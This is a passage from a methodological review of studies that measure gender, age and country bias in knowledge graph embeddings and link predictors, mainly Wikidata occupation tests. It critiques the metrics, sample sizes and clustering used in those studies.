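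Garg and colleagues carried out a systematic version of this test on the Google News embedding. They used the crowd workers' stereotype ratings from Bolukbasi and colleagues' study. Taken separately, the ratings explained 65.5% of the variation in the embedding's scores, and employment shares explained 45.2%. They then removed the part that employment could explain:

1. They predicted each occupation's embedding score from its employment share, and recorded how far the actual score was from the prediction.
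2. They did the same with the stereotype ratings.
3. They correlated the two sets of differences.

If two occupations each have equal numbers of men and women, but people think of one as women's work, its rating will be more female than its employment share predicts. If its embedding score is also more female than predicted, the embedding must reflect something that employment share doesn't capture. The correlation between the ratings' differences from their predicted values and the embedding scores' differences from theirs was 0.811. This is much better evidence that an embedding reflects stereotypes than a correlation with employment alone. It is not conclusive, because news articles and raters may both reflect past employment, which had different proportions of men and women. Adding employment shares from earlier decades to the prediction would help to rule this out.

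Du and colleagues could have done the same for graph embeddings, since the ratings already existed. Their published figures allow only a rough check. The group score and the individual score (with men and women averaged separately) have a correlation of 0.50, and both correlate with the census. Holding the census figures constant reduces their correlation with each other to about 0.16. One would expect a higher figure if both scores detected the same stereotypes beyond employment. This evidence is weak because the 0.50 may cover more occupations than the census comparison, and a comparison of about 40 occupations could easily miss a moderate correlation.

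In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten language models write 75 stories each about characters in 106 occupations, and inferred each character's gender from the name. They ranked the occupations by the share of male characters and compared this ranking with US labour statistics and with human ratings of stereotypes. For all ten models, the ranking was closer to the ratings, though the differences were mostly modest. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation was 0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with the labour statistics.

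Chen and colleagues found that the share of male characters was on average 14 to 29 percentage points below men's actual share of employment, depending on the model. The models overrepresented women across many occupations but kept much of the usual ordering of occupations from most male to most female, so rank correlations alone would not have revealed the overrepresentation.

For a graph embedding, a full test would need the gender shares in the graph as well as the census figures and stereotype ratings. Otherwise, a score that only reflects imbalances in the graph could look like evidence of stereotyping. Even this test would not detect unfair treatment, because that requires comparing people who are alike in the relevant respects, such as equally qualified applicants for the same job.

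## Measuring bias in predictions instead of in vectors

Du and colleagues' scores are differences between distances, which makes it hard to compare different types of model. Schwertmann and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the occupations that models predict instead of the vectors. They conclude that models that also read text are more biased than models that learn only from the graph. Their numbers support a weaker conclusion, because the graph-only models rarely predict an occupation correctly and one of the three measures mostly reflects how few women are in the data.

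### Comparing answers across models

Schwertmann and colleagues trained TransE, DistMult, RotatE and two variants of SimKGC, the model that uses text. The models' scores have no common unit, but every model ranks the candidates, so their predictions can be compared by rank. Models that rank "lawyer" first make the same prediction, even if they use different scoring formulas.

For each test fact of the form (person, occupation, ?), the program checks the top-ranked entity against the recorded occupation. It then looks up each person's gender in the graph and compares the results for men and women. The test uses "male" and "female" only as group labels, so it doesn't use the vectors for those two terms.

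A seed-term test would be hard to interpret for SimKGC, which uses the language model BERT to compute each entity's vector from a description, the opening of its Wikipedia article. The entities "male" and "female" had no descriptions in the data, so Schwertmann and colleagues used the openings of the articles on masculinity and femininity. Projecting an occupation onto male − female would therefore partly compare it with ideas about masculinity and femininity.

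Comparing predictions also has a weakness, because the models don't get the same information. SimKGC can read up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a person's Wikipedia biography, which usually names their occupation in the first sentence. TransE has to infer the occupation from other facts, such as employers and awards. A difference in bias could therefore come from the descriptions or from what BERT learned before training on the graph. Running SimKGC on names alone would help separate these two sources. The paper's appendix suggests using such short labels, but only to save computing time.

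### The people in the test

The dataset has 3.1 million facts from Wikidata, all about humans. Schwertmann and colleagues set aside 5% of them for testing, including 3,763 occupation facts. They kept the eight occupations with more than 100 test facts as separate classes and combined the rest into "other". They could find the person's gender for only 1,020 of these facts:

| Occupation | Men | Women | Women's share |
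|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 336 | 63 | 16% |
| Politician | 274 | 34 | 11% |
| Lawyer | 72 | 6 | 8% |
| Writer | 58 | 11 | 16% |
| Actor | 34 | 13 | 28% |
| Association football player | 31 | 1 | 3% |
| Screenwriter | 26 | 0 | 0% |
| Poet | 21 | 7 | 25% |
| Novelist | 19 | 14 | 42% |
| All | 871 | 149 | 15% |

Schwertmann and colleagues could have used many more facts, nearly all 3,763, if they had looked up genders in the full graph of 11 million facts, which records a gender for nearly everyone in it (1.50 million people). They looked only in a random sample of 3.1 million facts, which left out 72% of the gender facts. Using the full graph for the lookup would not have given the models any extra help. Elsewhere the paper lists about 3,700 facts as "used" for each model, which is probably the number before the gender lookup.

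Other traits had even less data. For citizenship, the test set has 357 occupation facts about Americans, 80 about French people and 74 about Britons, and the other 531 are spread over 110 countries. Schwertmann and colleagues therefore tested only gender.

### Larger gaps, partly in women's favour

The table shows precision (how many of a model's labels are correct) and recall (how many true holders it finds), each averaged over the nine classes:

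| Model | Precision, men | Precision, women | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| DistMult | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.109 | 0.108 |
| RotatE | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| SimKGC, basic variant | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| SimKGC, second variant | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

The second variant of SimKGC trains with additional kinds of false triples. The two text-reading models have precision gaps of 0.04 and 0.02 and recall gaps of 0.08 and 0.12. No graph-only model has a precision gap above 0.004 or a recall gap above 0.04.

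The recall gaps for SimKGC favour women, which Schwertmann and colleagues call surprising because the models had much less data about women. The gaps also complicate the conclusion that these models are more biased. The paper's example of harm is a model that predicts women's occupations less accurately than men's. By recall, TransE and RotatE fit that example, but SimKGC does the opposite.

The recall figures for women are also very uncertain. Every class has equal weight in the average, and the test includes only one female footballer, so whether a model predicts her occupation correctly changes women's average recall by a ninth, or 0.11, almost the whole gap of 0.12. Recall for female screenwriters is undefined because the test includes none. If the program counted it as zero, as such programs often do, leaving that class out would raise women's average from 0.43 to 0.48.

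The published gaps probably don't follow the paper's formula for averaging either. The formula averages the size of the gap in each occupation, ignoring its direction. But apart from rounding, every published gap equals the difference between the men's average and the women's average. This suggests that the program averaged across occupations before subtracting, which lets opposite gaps cancel. If recall were 20 points higher for women among actors and 20 points higher for men among lawyers, the formula would give an average gap of 20 points, but the difference between the averages would be zero.

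### Low accuracy that passes for fairness

The graph-only models look almost perfectly fair on precision because their precision is about 0.04 for both sexes, and two numbers that close to zero can't differ by much. Schwertmann and colleagues recognise this and call the models' precision and recall "dismal", but they still describe the results as fairly unbiased.

A program that put everybody in the class "other" would do about as well as DistMult. It would be correct for 336 of 871 men (39%) and 63 of 149 women (42%). Precision in the remaining eight classes would count as zero, so average precision would be 0.043 for men and 0.047 for women, the same as DistMult's. Recall would be 1 for "other" and 0 elsewhere, an average of 0.111 for both sexes, compared with DistMult's 0.109 for men and 0.108 for women. DistMult therefore probably put nearly everyone in "other". If so, its small precision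 gap shows only that a slightly larger share of the women have an occupation outside the eight.

The test counts a prediction as correct when the predicted and actual occupations both belong to "other", even if they differ. For example, predicting "nurse" for a female chemist counts as correct. The test therefore misses any stereotyped mistakes among these less common occupations, which make up 39% of the 1,020 facts.

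The gaps look different when expressed as ratios. TransE's recall is almost twice as high for men as for women (0.09 against 0.05), while SimKGC's is about 1.4 times as high for women as for men in the second variant. These ratios are also unreliable, because TransE finds so few people. Saying that the graph-only models were too inaccurate for a test of fairness would be more informative than ranking them as the fairest.

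The usual accuracy figures combine all relations and don't reveal the problem, so a bias study needs the accuracy for the relation it examines. Across all relations, TransE ranked the right tail first 32% of the time and DistMult 22%, but many of those tails are easy to guess. Gender facts make up 13.5% of the dataset, and about 83% of the people are men, so a program that answered "male" to every question about gender and answered nothing else would get about 11% of a representative test set right. Mohamed, Parambath and colleagues make the general point in *Popularity Agnostic Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that the standard ranking measures favour popular entities and relations.

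### A parity gap that mostly reflects the sex ratio

Schwertmann and colleagues report their largest gaps for demographic parity, from 0.32 for RotatE to 0.57 for the basic SimKGC. Their formula compares the share of men who get a label with the share of women who get it. But their explanation in words describes a different comparison, between the percentages of men and women among the people labelled as lawyers.

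The published numbers match the paper's verbal description but not its formula. If each person gets one of nine labels, the shares of men who get each label add up to 1 and average 0.11, whatever the model predicts, and the same is true for women. But the paper reports averages of 0.77 for men and 0.23 for women in the second SimKGC variant, and the two averages add up to 1 for every model. They must therefore be averages of the proportions of men and women among the people who got each label.

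This makes a large difference to what counts as fair:

| Predictor | Gap by the formula | Gap as published |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Random labels that ignore gender | about 0 | about 0.71 |

A perfect predictor would show a gap of 0.67, because women hold an average of 16.5% of the facts in each class and men hold 83.5%, a difference of 67 points. Combining all the classes instead of averaging them gives 0.71. Random labels would also give about 0.71 in a large sample, since women would be about 15% of the people in every class.

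All five models have smaller gaps than the perfect predictor, and the text-reading models come closest to it. Their larger demographic parity gaps are therefore not evidence of greater bias and may only reflect their greater accuracy. The paper also overstates the difference between the two kinds of model. It subtracts DistMult's 0.47 from SimKGC's 0.57 to get 0.10, but TransE has the largest gap of the graph-only models, at 0.51, so the difference is 0.06.

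The predicted proportions are more useful when compared with the actual proportions for each occupation, as Schwertmann and colleagues do for the second SimKGC variant. Women are 40% of the people this variant labels as poets but 25% of the poets in the test data. They are 20% of the predicted screenwriters, although the test data has no female screenwriters. For novelists, both shares are 42%.

The paper reports that the model overestimates women's share by 8 percentage points on average. That figure is the difference between women's predicted share averaged over classes (23%) and their share of all the facts (15%). Averaging both figures over classes reduces the difference to about 6 points. Random mistakes could explain some of it. About 15% of the people randomly mislabeled as screenwriters or footballers would be women, which would raise women's share of both classes. But random mistakes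 would lower women's share of the predicted poets, so the result for poets either has another explanation or is due to chance, as the class has only 28 actual poets.

### When every mistake counts the same

Schwertmann and colleagues note that their measures ignore how bad a mistake is, so calling a novelist a writer counts the same as calling her a diplomat. They suggest grouping similar occupations, which could change the comparison between men and women. Four of the nine classes are kinds of writer, and they include 21% of the women but only 14% of the men. A model that often confuses poets, novelists and writers will therefore make these minor mistakes more often for women.

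People with several occupations cause a similar problem. If someone is both a poet and a novelist, and only "poet" is in the test set, the answer "novelist" is true but counts as wrong. Schwertmann and colleagues assume this affects men and women equally. That may be right, but they don't check whether one group has more recorded occupations per person.

Taking only the top answer also discards the rest of the ranking, so a model that ranks a lawyer's true occupation second scores the same as one that ranks it 900th. In *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, Mattos, Lina and Silva (2026) argue that demographic parity is unsuitable for ranking tasks such as link prediction. They study links within and between groups, not people's occupations, but their objection seems relevant whenever a user sees a ranked list instead of a single answer.

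The paper also notes that its test set may not be representative of the rest of the data, and that it studies only men and women because the graph has so few people of other genders. The genders in Wikidata were entered by editors who are largely anonymous, so some may not match how the people identify. The paper's definition of bias also leaves out stereotypes and real-world employment.

### Testing language models that complete facts

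SimKGC is small and old compared with current language models, but researchers studying bias in link prediction have been slow to move beyond graph embeddings. Das, Soni and colleagues, for example, tested only graph embedding methods in 2025. Several related studies suggest ways to test newer systems.

One approach is to test what a model predicts about a person when given only a first name. Kocijan, Jang and Lukasiewicz did this in *Pre-training and Diagnosing Knowledge Base Completion Models* (2024), using models that compute vectors from the names of entities with small neural networks. The models completed triples such as (Mary, is, ?) by choosing among 50 occupations, half held mostly by women in the United States and half mostly by men. A first name gives no information about the right answer except through gender and similar associations, so an unbiased model should do no better than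 chance. The predictions often followed gender stereotypes.

Kocijan and colleagues then added evidence, such as (Mary, repairs, cars), to see whether the models would infer that Mary is a car mechanic. The stereotypes persisted. This is a clearer failure than guessing from a name alone, because "childcare worker" may be a reasonable statistical guess for an unknown Mary but not for one who repairs cars. Biased predictions also appeared when the models started from random vectors instead of word embeddings, so the word embeddings weren't their only source.

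*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) used a similar design with large language models, putting different first names into biographies and asking the models to choose among 28 occupations. It reports higher recall when the gender associated with the name matched the stereotype of the occupation. Because the biography can stay the same while the name changes, this design comes closer to isolating gender than a comparison of real men and women with different careers. However, it tests how models process text, and link predictors often don't take biographies as input.

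Testing on famous people raises a different problem, because a language model may have memorised their occupations. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three commercial models the names of 995 people with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. The models recognised 93–99% of them, and chose the right one of 16 occupation classes for 91–93% of those they recognised. Low accuracy would therefore be less of a problem than it was for DistMult, at least for famous people. But a recall gap could then arise because the model has memorised the occupations of more men than women, even without any stereotype about occupations. Testing men and women of similar fame would reduce this problem.

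A language model can also generate the graph. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined 100 million triples from GPT-4.1. A program collected the triples by asking the model for facts about one subject, then about every new entity in the answers, and so on. Among entities with a recorded gender, there are 1.16 females for every male, compared with about 0.2 in Wikidata. Some occupations are still heavily skewed, with 39.5 women per man among nurses and 0.38 among software engineers. About 75% of the facts in the graph are accurate.

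The ratio of 1.16 doesn't show that GPT-4.1 has information about more women than men. The graph gives a gender for only about 22% of its people, and the model may state gender more often when the person is a woman. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports the opposite imbalance in a later graph from the same project, with 70,000 male and 34,000 female entries. A researcher would need to look up the missing genders elsewhere before treating either ratio as a bias of the language model. Schwertmann and colleagues could have done a similar check for the other 2,743 facts in their test.

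## Comparing 21 countries and regions in Wikidata

Most of the bias scores so far come from graphs that mix people from many countries. In *Diversity matters*, Das, Guda and colleagues (2023) tested whether such scores change with the country or the embedding model. Das and Soni later extended the comparison to 21 countries and regions and concluded that bias in link prediction separates the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) from the Global South. Both studies found large differences between countries, but many of these could come from differences in how much data Wikidata has on each country.

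### One ranking, thirteen lists

Das and colleagues built a graph of 22 million triples about people from 12 countries and the Arabian Peninsula, and trained TransE and ComplEx on it. For each country, they took the occupations with at least one man and one woman and ranked them by the update-based score. They compared lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

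The lists differed a lot between countries. The 20 most male occupations in the United States had an average similarity with the lists for the other countries of 0.32 under TransE and only 0.15 under ComplEx. Das and colleagues attribute the differences to culture, and note that ComplEx picks out occupations such as sitarist for India, Islamic jurist for Arabia and bhikkhu (a Buddhist monk) for Japan.

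For ComplEx, this explanation can't be right if the program follows the published formula. The person cancels out of the update-based score, and all 13 lists use the same embedding, so "banker" has the same score in India as in France. The lists can differ only because some occupations are missing from some countries.

The effect can be large. The graph has 1,886 occupations for the United States and 100 for Kenya. Even if the American data included all 100 Kenyan occupations and gave them the same scores, only about one of the top 20 American occupations would be likely to appear in the Kenyan data. The two lists would then have a similarity of about 0.03.

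TransE is different because Das and colleagues used a distance that sums the absolute differences in each dimension, so the person's embedding does not cancel out and the scores can vary between countries. Some of the variation in the TransE lists may therefore reflect real differences between the people in the data.

### Embedding ranks against data ranks

Das and colleagues also asked whether an embedding changes the bias already in its data. They took the 20 occupations with the highest values of Bourli's data score (men's share minus women's share) and calculated, for each one,

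deviation = 1 ÷ (rank in the data) − 1 ÷ (rank in the embedding)

An occupation that is first in the data and tenth in the embedding has a deviation of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The averages for TransE and ComplEx range from 0.07 to 0.18, and Das and colleagues conclude that the embeddings alter the bias in the data.

The maximum possible average is 0.18. The average reaches it only when all 20 occupations fall far down a long list, as the most male occupations in the United States and Germany do under TransE. An average of zero, the minimum, doesn't mean that the rankings agree. If the embedding exactly reversed the order of the top 20, the average would still be zero, because the same 20 fractions would cancel. A single occupation can also change the average considerably. If it comes first in the embedding instead of far down the list, the average drops by about 0.05.

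The larger problem is that the two rankings measure different things. The data score favours common occupations, so footballers and politicians lead the male list in almost every country, while epidemiologist and hydrologist count as neutral. The update-based score doesn't favour common occupations. A large deviation between the rankings therefore doesn't show that training altered the bias, since the difference in scoring could produce it even if the bias stayed the same.

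### Agreement no better than chance

The comparison between TransE and ComplEx is more direct because it uses the same score for both. Das and colleagues found little overlap between the two models' lists, with exceptionally little for Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The lists for Arabia, Kenya and South Africa overlap more.

The number of occupations explains most of this pattern. Two random selections of 80 Kenyan occupations out of 100 would share 64 on average, a similarity of 64 ÷ 96 = 0.67. The same calculation for other countries gives much lower figures:

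| Country or region | Occupations | Similarity expected by chance | 80 most male | 80 most female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 100 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Arabia | 200 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| India | 430 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Brazil | 527 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| France | 1,272 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| United States | 1,886 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In 11 of the 13 cases, the two models' rankings of the most male occupations overlap no more than expected by chance. The overlap is somewhat greater for the most female occupations, and exceeds chance everywhere except Kenya. The agreement is weaker than Das and colleagues' description of "minimal overlap" suggests, because some overlap would occur even if the rankings were unrelated.

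Fisher and colleagues found much better agreement between the same two models on Freebase, at least for the most female occupations, but they listed only occupations with at least 20 people. Das and colleagues required only one man and one woman per occupation, and their lists include entries like "charlatan", "erudite" and "discussion moderator". Rare occupations appear in few triples, so their scores probably depend heavily on the random starting values of their vectors. Training the same model twice would show how much of the disagreement comes from this instability. A third model, DistMult, also disagreed with the other two, but it was much less accurate at link prediction, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.23, against 0.68 for TransE and 0.77 for ComplEx.

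### Adding women to the training data

Changing the data while keeping the model the same is a cleaner way to separate bias in the data from bias added by the model. Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021) did this with small subsets of Wikidata and DBpedia in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased*. They argue that the data cause the bias and that experts should correct the data instead of the models.

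They first tried to create artificial women by interpolating between the vectors of real ones, but the predictions stayed unbalanced. They then added real women from the full graphs, choosing those whose facts used relations and values already in the subset. For DBpedia, they also removed some men. They aimed for about as many women as men in each of the five most common occupations. This worked for footballers, where women's share rose from 0.9% to 49.5%, but women were still only 26.5% of physicists.

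Radstok and colleagues trained TransE and DistMult on each version and asked for the 100 most likely holders of each occupation. They compared women's share of these 100 people with women's share of the actual holders, much as Bourli had done in testing for amplification. Averaged over the five occupations, and ignoring direction, the gaps in percentage points were:

| Graph | Model | Original data | Balanced data |
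|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | TransE | 2.6 | 24.6 |
| Wikidata | DistMult | 3.4 | 15.9 |
| DBpedia | TransE | 3.9 | 15.1 |
| DBpedia | DistMult | 1.7 | 9.7 |

After balancing, the predictions included more women but matched the data much less closely. Under TransE, women made up 49.5% of footballers in the balanced Wikidata subset but 91.9% of predicted footballers.

Radstok and colleagues suspect that predictions vary more when the graph has more people. Random variation would push some shares up and others down, but on Wikidata all ten went up. The way they selected the women may explain this better. Women chosen for having typical facts could lie closer to the typical footballer than the men do, and so fill the top of the ranking.

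The small gaps in the original data are also weaker evidence than they seem. The original Wikidata subset had only two female physicists, so a model whose top 100 contained only real physicists could include at most two women. The share of women in that top 100 would have been close to the actual 1.8% whatever the model had learned about gender.

The balanced DBpedia data show most clearly that the choice of model also affects the gender balance of predictions. Women are 54% of the people in the five occupations, but they make up 57% of TransE's predictions and 39% of DistMult's, although both models trained on the same triples. For officeholders, the shares are 84% and 53%. By Radstok and colleagues' criterion, a gap that remains after balancing means that the models are biased or have picked up a bias that the analysis missed. Their results therefore support correcting the data as one step,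 but not the claim that the data are the whole cause.

### Predicting hidden occupations

Das and Soni measured predictions instead of vectors. They call their method AuditLP and applied it to 3.2 million people, according to Das (2025), in *Collaborative Challenges in Wikipedia and Wikidata*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments. The method has four steps:

1. For each occupation in a country with at least two men and two women, the program hides the occupation link of half the holders, keeping the ratio of men to women.
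2. It trains a separate embedding for each country on the remaining triples.
3. A small neural network receives the vectors for a person, the occupation relation and an occupation, and answers whether the person has that occupation. The hidden links are the true cases, and an equal number of people without the occupation are the false ones. The network trains on 80% of these cases, and the other 20% are for testing.
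4. The program compares the network's recall and false positive rate between groups. The false positive rate is the share of people without the occupation to whom the network wrongly assigns it.

Two of the embedding methods, TransE and DistMult, are familiar. CompGCN is a graph neural network, and GeKC turns an embedding into a model that can also generate triples. Averaged over occupations and countries, recall was as follows:

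| Embedding | Men | Women | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| DistMult | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| CompGCN | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| GeKC | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

These figures are far higher than the recall Schwertmann and colleagues reported for graph-only models, mainly because the task is easier. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, since there are equal numbers of true and false cases, and telling a footballer from a random person is much simpler than naming a person's occupation.

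The gender gaps are small compared with the spread. For TransE, the standard deviation is 0.09 for men and 0.10 for women, and for GeKC it is 0.09 for both. If each country contributes one figure to the average, TransE's gap of 0.04 is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance, while GeKC's gap of 0.09 is about 3.2 standard errors and is probably real. Comparing men with women within each country would be more precise, but Das and Soni don't report that comparison.

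Age is a new trait in these studies. Das and Soni call people aged 19–45 in January 2024 "young" and people aged 60–90 "old", and leave out everyone in between. In their results, tennis player and boxer are young-biased in many countries, and sports commentator is old-biased. But Wikidata still lists a retired champion of 75 as a tennis player, so the test compares people born in different decades. A difference in recall may only mean that editors have entered more facts about recent players.

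### Labels that depend on a few people

An occupation counts as male-biased if recall is higher for men by at least a set threshold, or if recall is equal and the false positive rate is higher for men by at least a second threshold. Female-biased occupations are defined the same way, with women in place of men. An occupation is neutral if both differences are below 0.01. In the United States, for example, real estate broker is male-biased and pornographic actor is female-biased.

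Many of these labels must depend on very few people. The program hides half the holders of an occupation and tests on a fifth of those, so the test includes only about a tenth of all holders. An occupation with ten women has one woman in the test on average, and her result alone determines women's recall. If an occupation has only two men and two women, the test may include nobody of one gender.

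Suppose the network has a 90% chance of finding each person with an occupation, man or woman, and the test for that occupation includes 20 men and 2 women. Men's and women's recall will be equal only about 10% of the time. Women's recall will be higher about 71% of the time, because the network will find both women and miss at least one man. Men's recall will be higher about 19% of the time. Chance alone can therefore make most occupations look biased, and those with few women look female-biased.

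The thresholds could filter out such accidents, but the one for gender is very low. Das and Soni set it at the average difference in recall minus one standard deviation, and set the one for age at the average plus one standard deviation. If the differences follow a bell curve around zero and the program ignores their signs, the gender rule labels about 85% of occupations as biased and the age rule about 16%. We therefore can't tell from the number of labels whether gender or age has more influence.

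If the program keeps the signs, the gender threshold may be negative. For example, an average difference of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.10 would give a threshold of −0.06, and an occupation with a difference of 0.02 would count as both male-biased and female-biased. This might explain why Das's thesis lists physician and comics artist in Spain under both labels for TransE, though a copying error is also possible.

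The labels also change with the embedding. In Das's examples, real estate broker in the United States is male-biased under TransE but female-biased under GeKC. Human rights activist in Arabia is male-biased under TransE and female-biased under CompGCN. In Australia, judoka is old-biased under TransE and young-biased under DistMult. Das doesn't report how often the labels reverse like this across all occupations, which would be a simple test of whether they are reliable.

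### Clusters of countries

To look for a global pattern, Das and Soni summarised each country in five numbers. These count the occupations that are male-biased by recall, male-biased by false positives, female-biased by recall, female-biased by false positives, and neutral. A clustering algorithm then grouped the countries by these profiles, and Das and Soni compared the average social and economic indices of the groups:

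| Index | TransE, North 1 | TransE, North 2 | TransE, South | GeKC, North | GeKC, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | $44,828 | $30,606 | $11,807 | $49,916 | $18,194 |
| Human Development Index | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Gender Gap Index (higher is more equal) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Gini coefficient (higher is less equal) | 35.8 | 37.0 | 40.3 | 35.8 | 38.8 |

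Das and Soni conclude that the bias mirrors the world's economic division, and the indices do show that the clusters differ in wealth. But a country's profile is a sum over its occupations, and Das and Soni don't mention dividing by the number of occupations. A country with 1,000 occupations and a profile of (400, 40, 400, 40, 120) has the same mix of labels as one with 100 occupations and a profile of (40, 4, 40, 4, 12), but the two profiles are 523 apart. A third country with a profile of (60, 0, 30, 0, 10) has a much more male-biased mix but is only 23 away from the second. An algorithm that uses these distances would mostly sort countries by how many occupations they have.

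Twelve of the 21 countries and regions also appear in Das and colleagues' earlier dataset, which gives the number of occupations in each. The clusters for gender follow these numbers closely:

| Country or region | Occupations | TransE | DistMult | CompGCN | GeKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, France, Germany, UK, Australia, Japan | 683–1,886 | North | North | North | North |
| Russia | 676 | North | North | North | South |
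| Brazil | 527 | South | North 2 | North | South |
| India | 430 | South | South | South | South |
| Argentina | 420 | North | North 2 | South | North |
| South Africa | 290 | South | South | South | South |
| Arabia | 200 | South | South | South | South |

CompGCN puts all of these 12 with at least 527 occupations in the North and all with 430 or fewer in the South. Argentina is the only clear exception under TransE and GeKC. Wealth explains the split almost as well as the amount of data does, because Wikidata holds more data on rich countries. The two explanations are easier to separate for New Zealand, South Korea and Israel, which are rich but probably have fewer recorded occupations than France or Germany. CompGCN puts all three in the South, along with Nigeria and Egypt, and puts Brazil in the North. But GeKC puts Spain in the South, which is hard to explain by either wealth or the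 amount of data.

The results for age also suggest that the clusters reflect the amount of data. CompGCN produces exactly the same two clusters for age as for gender. Stereotypes about women and about older people need not vary across countries in the same way, but the number of occupations in a country's data is the same whichever trait a researcher tests. Das and Soni instead treat the recurrence of the pattern across embedding methods as a sign that it is universal.

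The amount of data depends partly on what editors import. Radstok and colleagues found that researcher was the most common occupation in Wikidata, at 20% of people, and traced this to data from academic articles. A country whose sports or university databases are easy to copy could gain hundreds of occupations without any change in its society.

### Occupations with opposite labels

Das and Soni also looked for occupations that are male-biased in one cluster and female-biased in the other. They report that intellectual occupations, such as diplomat and businessperson, tend to be male-biased in the North and female-biased in the South, while physical ones, such as swimmer and basketball player, tend to be the opposite. They connect this with women's greater access to physical jobs in rich countries.

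Das and Soni's lists don't support such a clear pattern. Under TransE, businessperson, photographer and physician are listed as both male-biased and female-biased, presumably because the direction of bias differs between countries within a cluster. Lawyer, scientist and university teacher are listed as female-biased in the North, although they involve little physical work. Under CompGCN, the pattern is close to the reverse of the one they describe. Boxer, swimmer and rugby union player are male-biased in the North, and diplomat, poet and businessperson are female-biased there.

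### A check with equal amounts of data

A researcher could separate the two explanations by drawing the same number of people and occupations from each country, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and retraining the embeddings. The profiles should then contain the share of occupations with each label instead of the count. If repeated draws still separated rich countries from poor ones, the amount of data would no longer be a plausible explanation. Some countries may have too few women in most occupations to be included. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) describes open-source tools for auditing coverage by gender, citizenship and place of birth, which could help identify these countries.

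Another check would take less computation because it needs no retraining. The researcher could shuffle the recorded genders among the tested holders of each occupation, do the same among the tested non-holders, then repeat the labelling and clustering. Shuffling breaks any real link between gender and the network's mistakes but leaves the amount of data unchanged. If the North and South still formed separate clusters, the clusters would not be evidence of gender bias.

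## Which people and traits the seed terms leave out

When Kraft and Usbeck reviewed the field in 2022, every study of graph embeddings they found treated gender as male or female, and nearly every one tested occupation. A few also covered ethnicity, religion or nationality. Later researchers have added countries and newer models, but they still mostly compare the same groups and largely test occupation.

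| Study | Groups compared | Attribute | Graph | Embedding models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues, 2019 | Men and women; one pair each for ethnicity, religion and nationality | Occupation | Wikidata, FB3M | TransE, ComplEx |
| Bourli, 2020–21 | Men and women; also religion, nationality and ethnicity on FB13 | Occupation | Wikidata, FB13 | TransE, TransH |
| Arduini and colleagues, 2020 | Men and women | Occupation | DBpedia | TransH, TransD |
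| Keidar and colleagues, 2021 | The most common relations describing people, including gender on FB15k-237 | Occupation | FB15k-237, Wikidata5m | TransE, ComplEx, DistMult, RotatE |
| Radstok and colleagues, 2021 | Men and women | Occupation | Wikidata, DBpedia | TransE, DistMult |
| Du and colleagues, 2022 | Men and women | Occupation | FB5M | TransE |
| Schwertmann and colleagues, 2023 | Men and women | Occupation | Wikidata | TransE, DistMult, RotatE, SimKGC |
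| Das and colleagues, 2023 | Men and women, in 13 countries and regions | Occupation | Wikidata | TransE, ComplEx, DistMult |
| Das, Soni and colleagues, 2025 | Men and women, younger and older people, in 21 countries and regions | Occupation | Wikidata | TransE, DistMult, CompGCN, GeKC |

Age is the only trait in the table that is new since 2022. Research on gaps in Wikidata's content has much the same limits. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers on such gaps and concludes that this work can't establish whether the gender gap extends beyond men and women, because most studies use only those two categories.

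Whether a study finds bias can depend on which traits its seed terms cover. Kraft and Usbeck describe a test of ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense facts, in which researchers turned triples into sentences and used classifiers to rate them as positive, neutral or negative. Several entities related to Islam were rated negatively, but there was no significant difference for gender.

A test limited to occupations would also miss bias in other attributes. In another study that Kraft and Usbeck summarise, a program for extracting facts from text recognised the relation "spouse" more reliably for men than for women, although the data had more examples of it for women.

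Schwertmann and colleagues considered using people's universities instead of their occupations. Their test set has 8,684 such facts, but they cover 1,919 institutions, and only Harvard, Yale and the University of Michigan appear more than 100 times. Over 90% of the facts would have fallen into the class "other". The researchers say similar problems rule out the other relations they considered. That seems doubtful for party membership, because a few large parties probably account for many of the roughly 1,760 such facts in the test set.

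### One property for sex and gender

Wikidata has a single property called "sex or gender". The original policy allowed only "male", "female" and "intersex", according to *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015). Metilli and Paolini report in *Non-Binary Gender Representation in Wikidata* that by December 2021 editors were using 31 values and the guidelines allowed 40. They also note that a person can have several values at once.

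Fisher and colleagues accept that giving people one fixed gender label is a problem, but they attribute it to the structure of knowledge graphs. This is only partly right for Wikidata. Its "sex or gender" property does mix the two concepts, but it can hold dozens of values, and the researchers chose only two as seeds.

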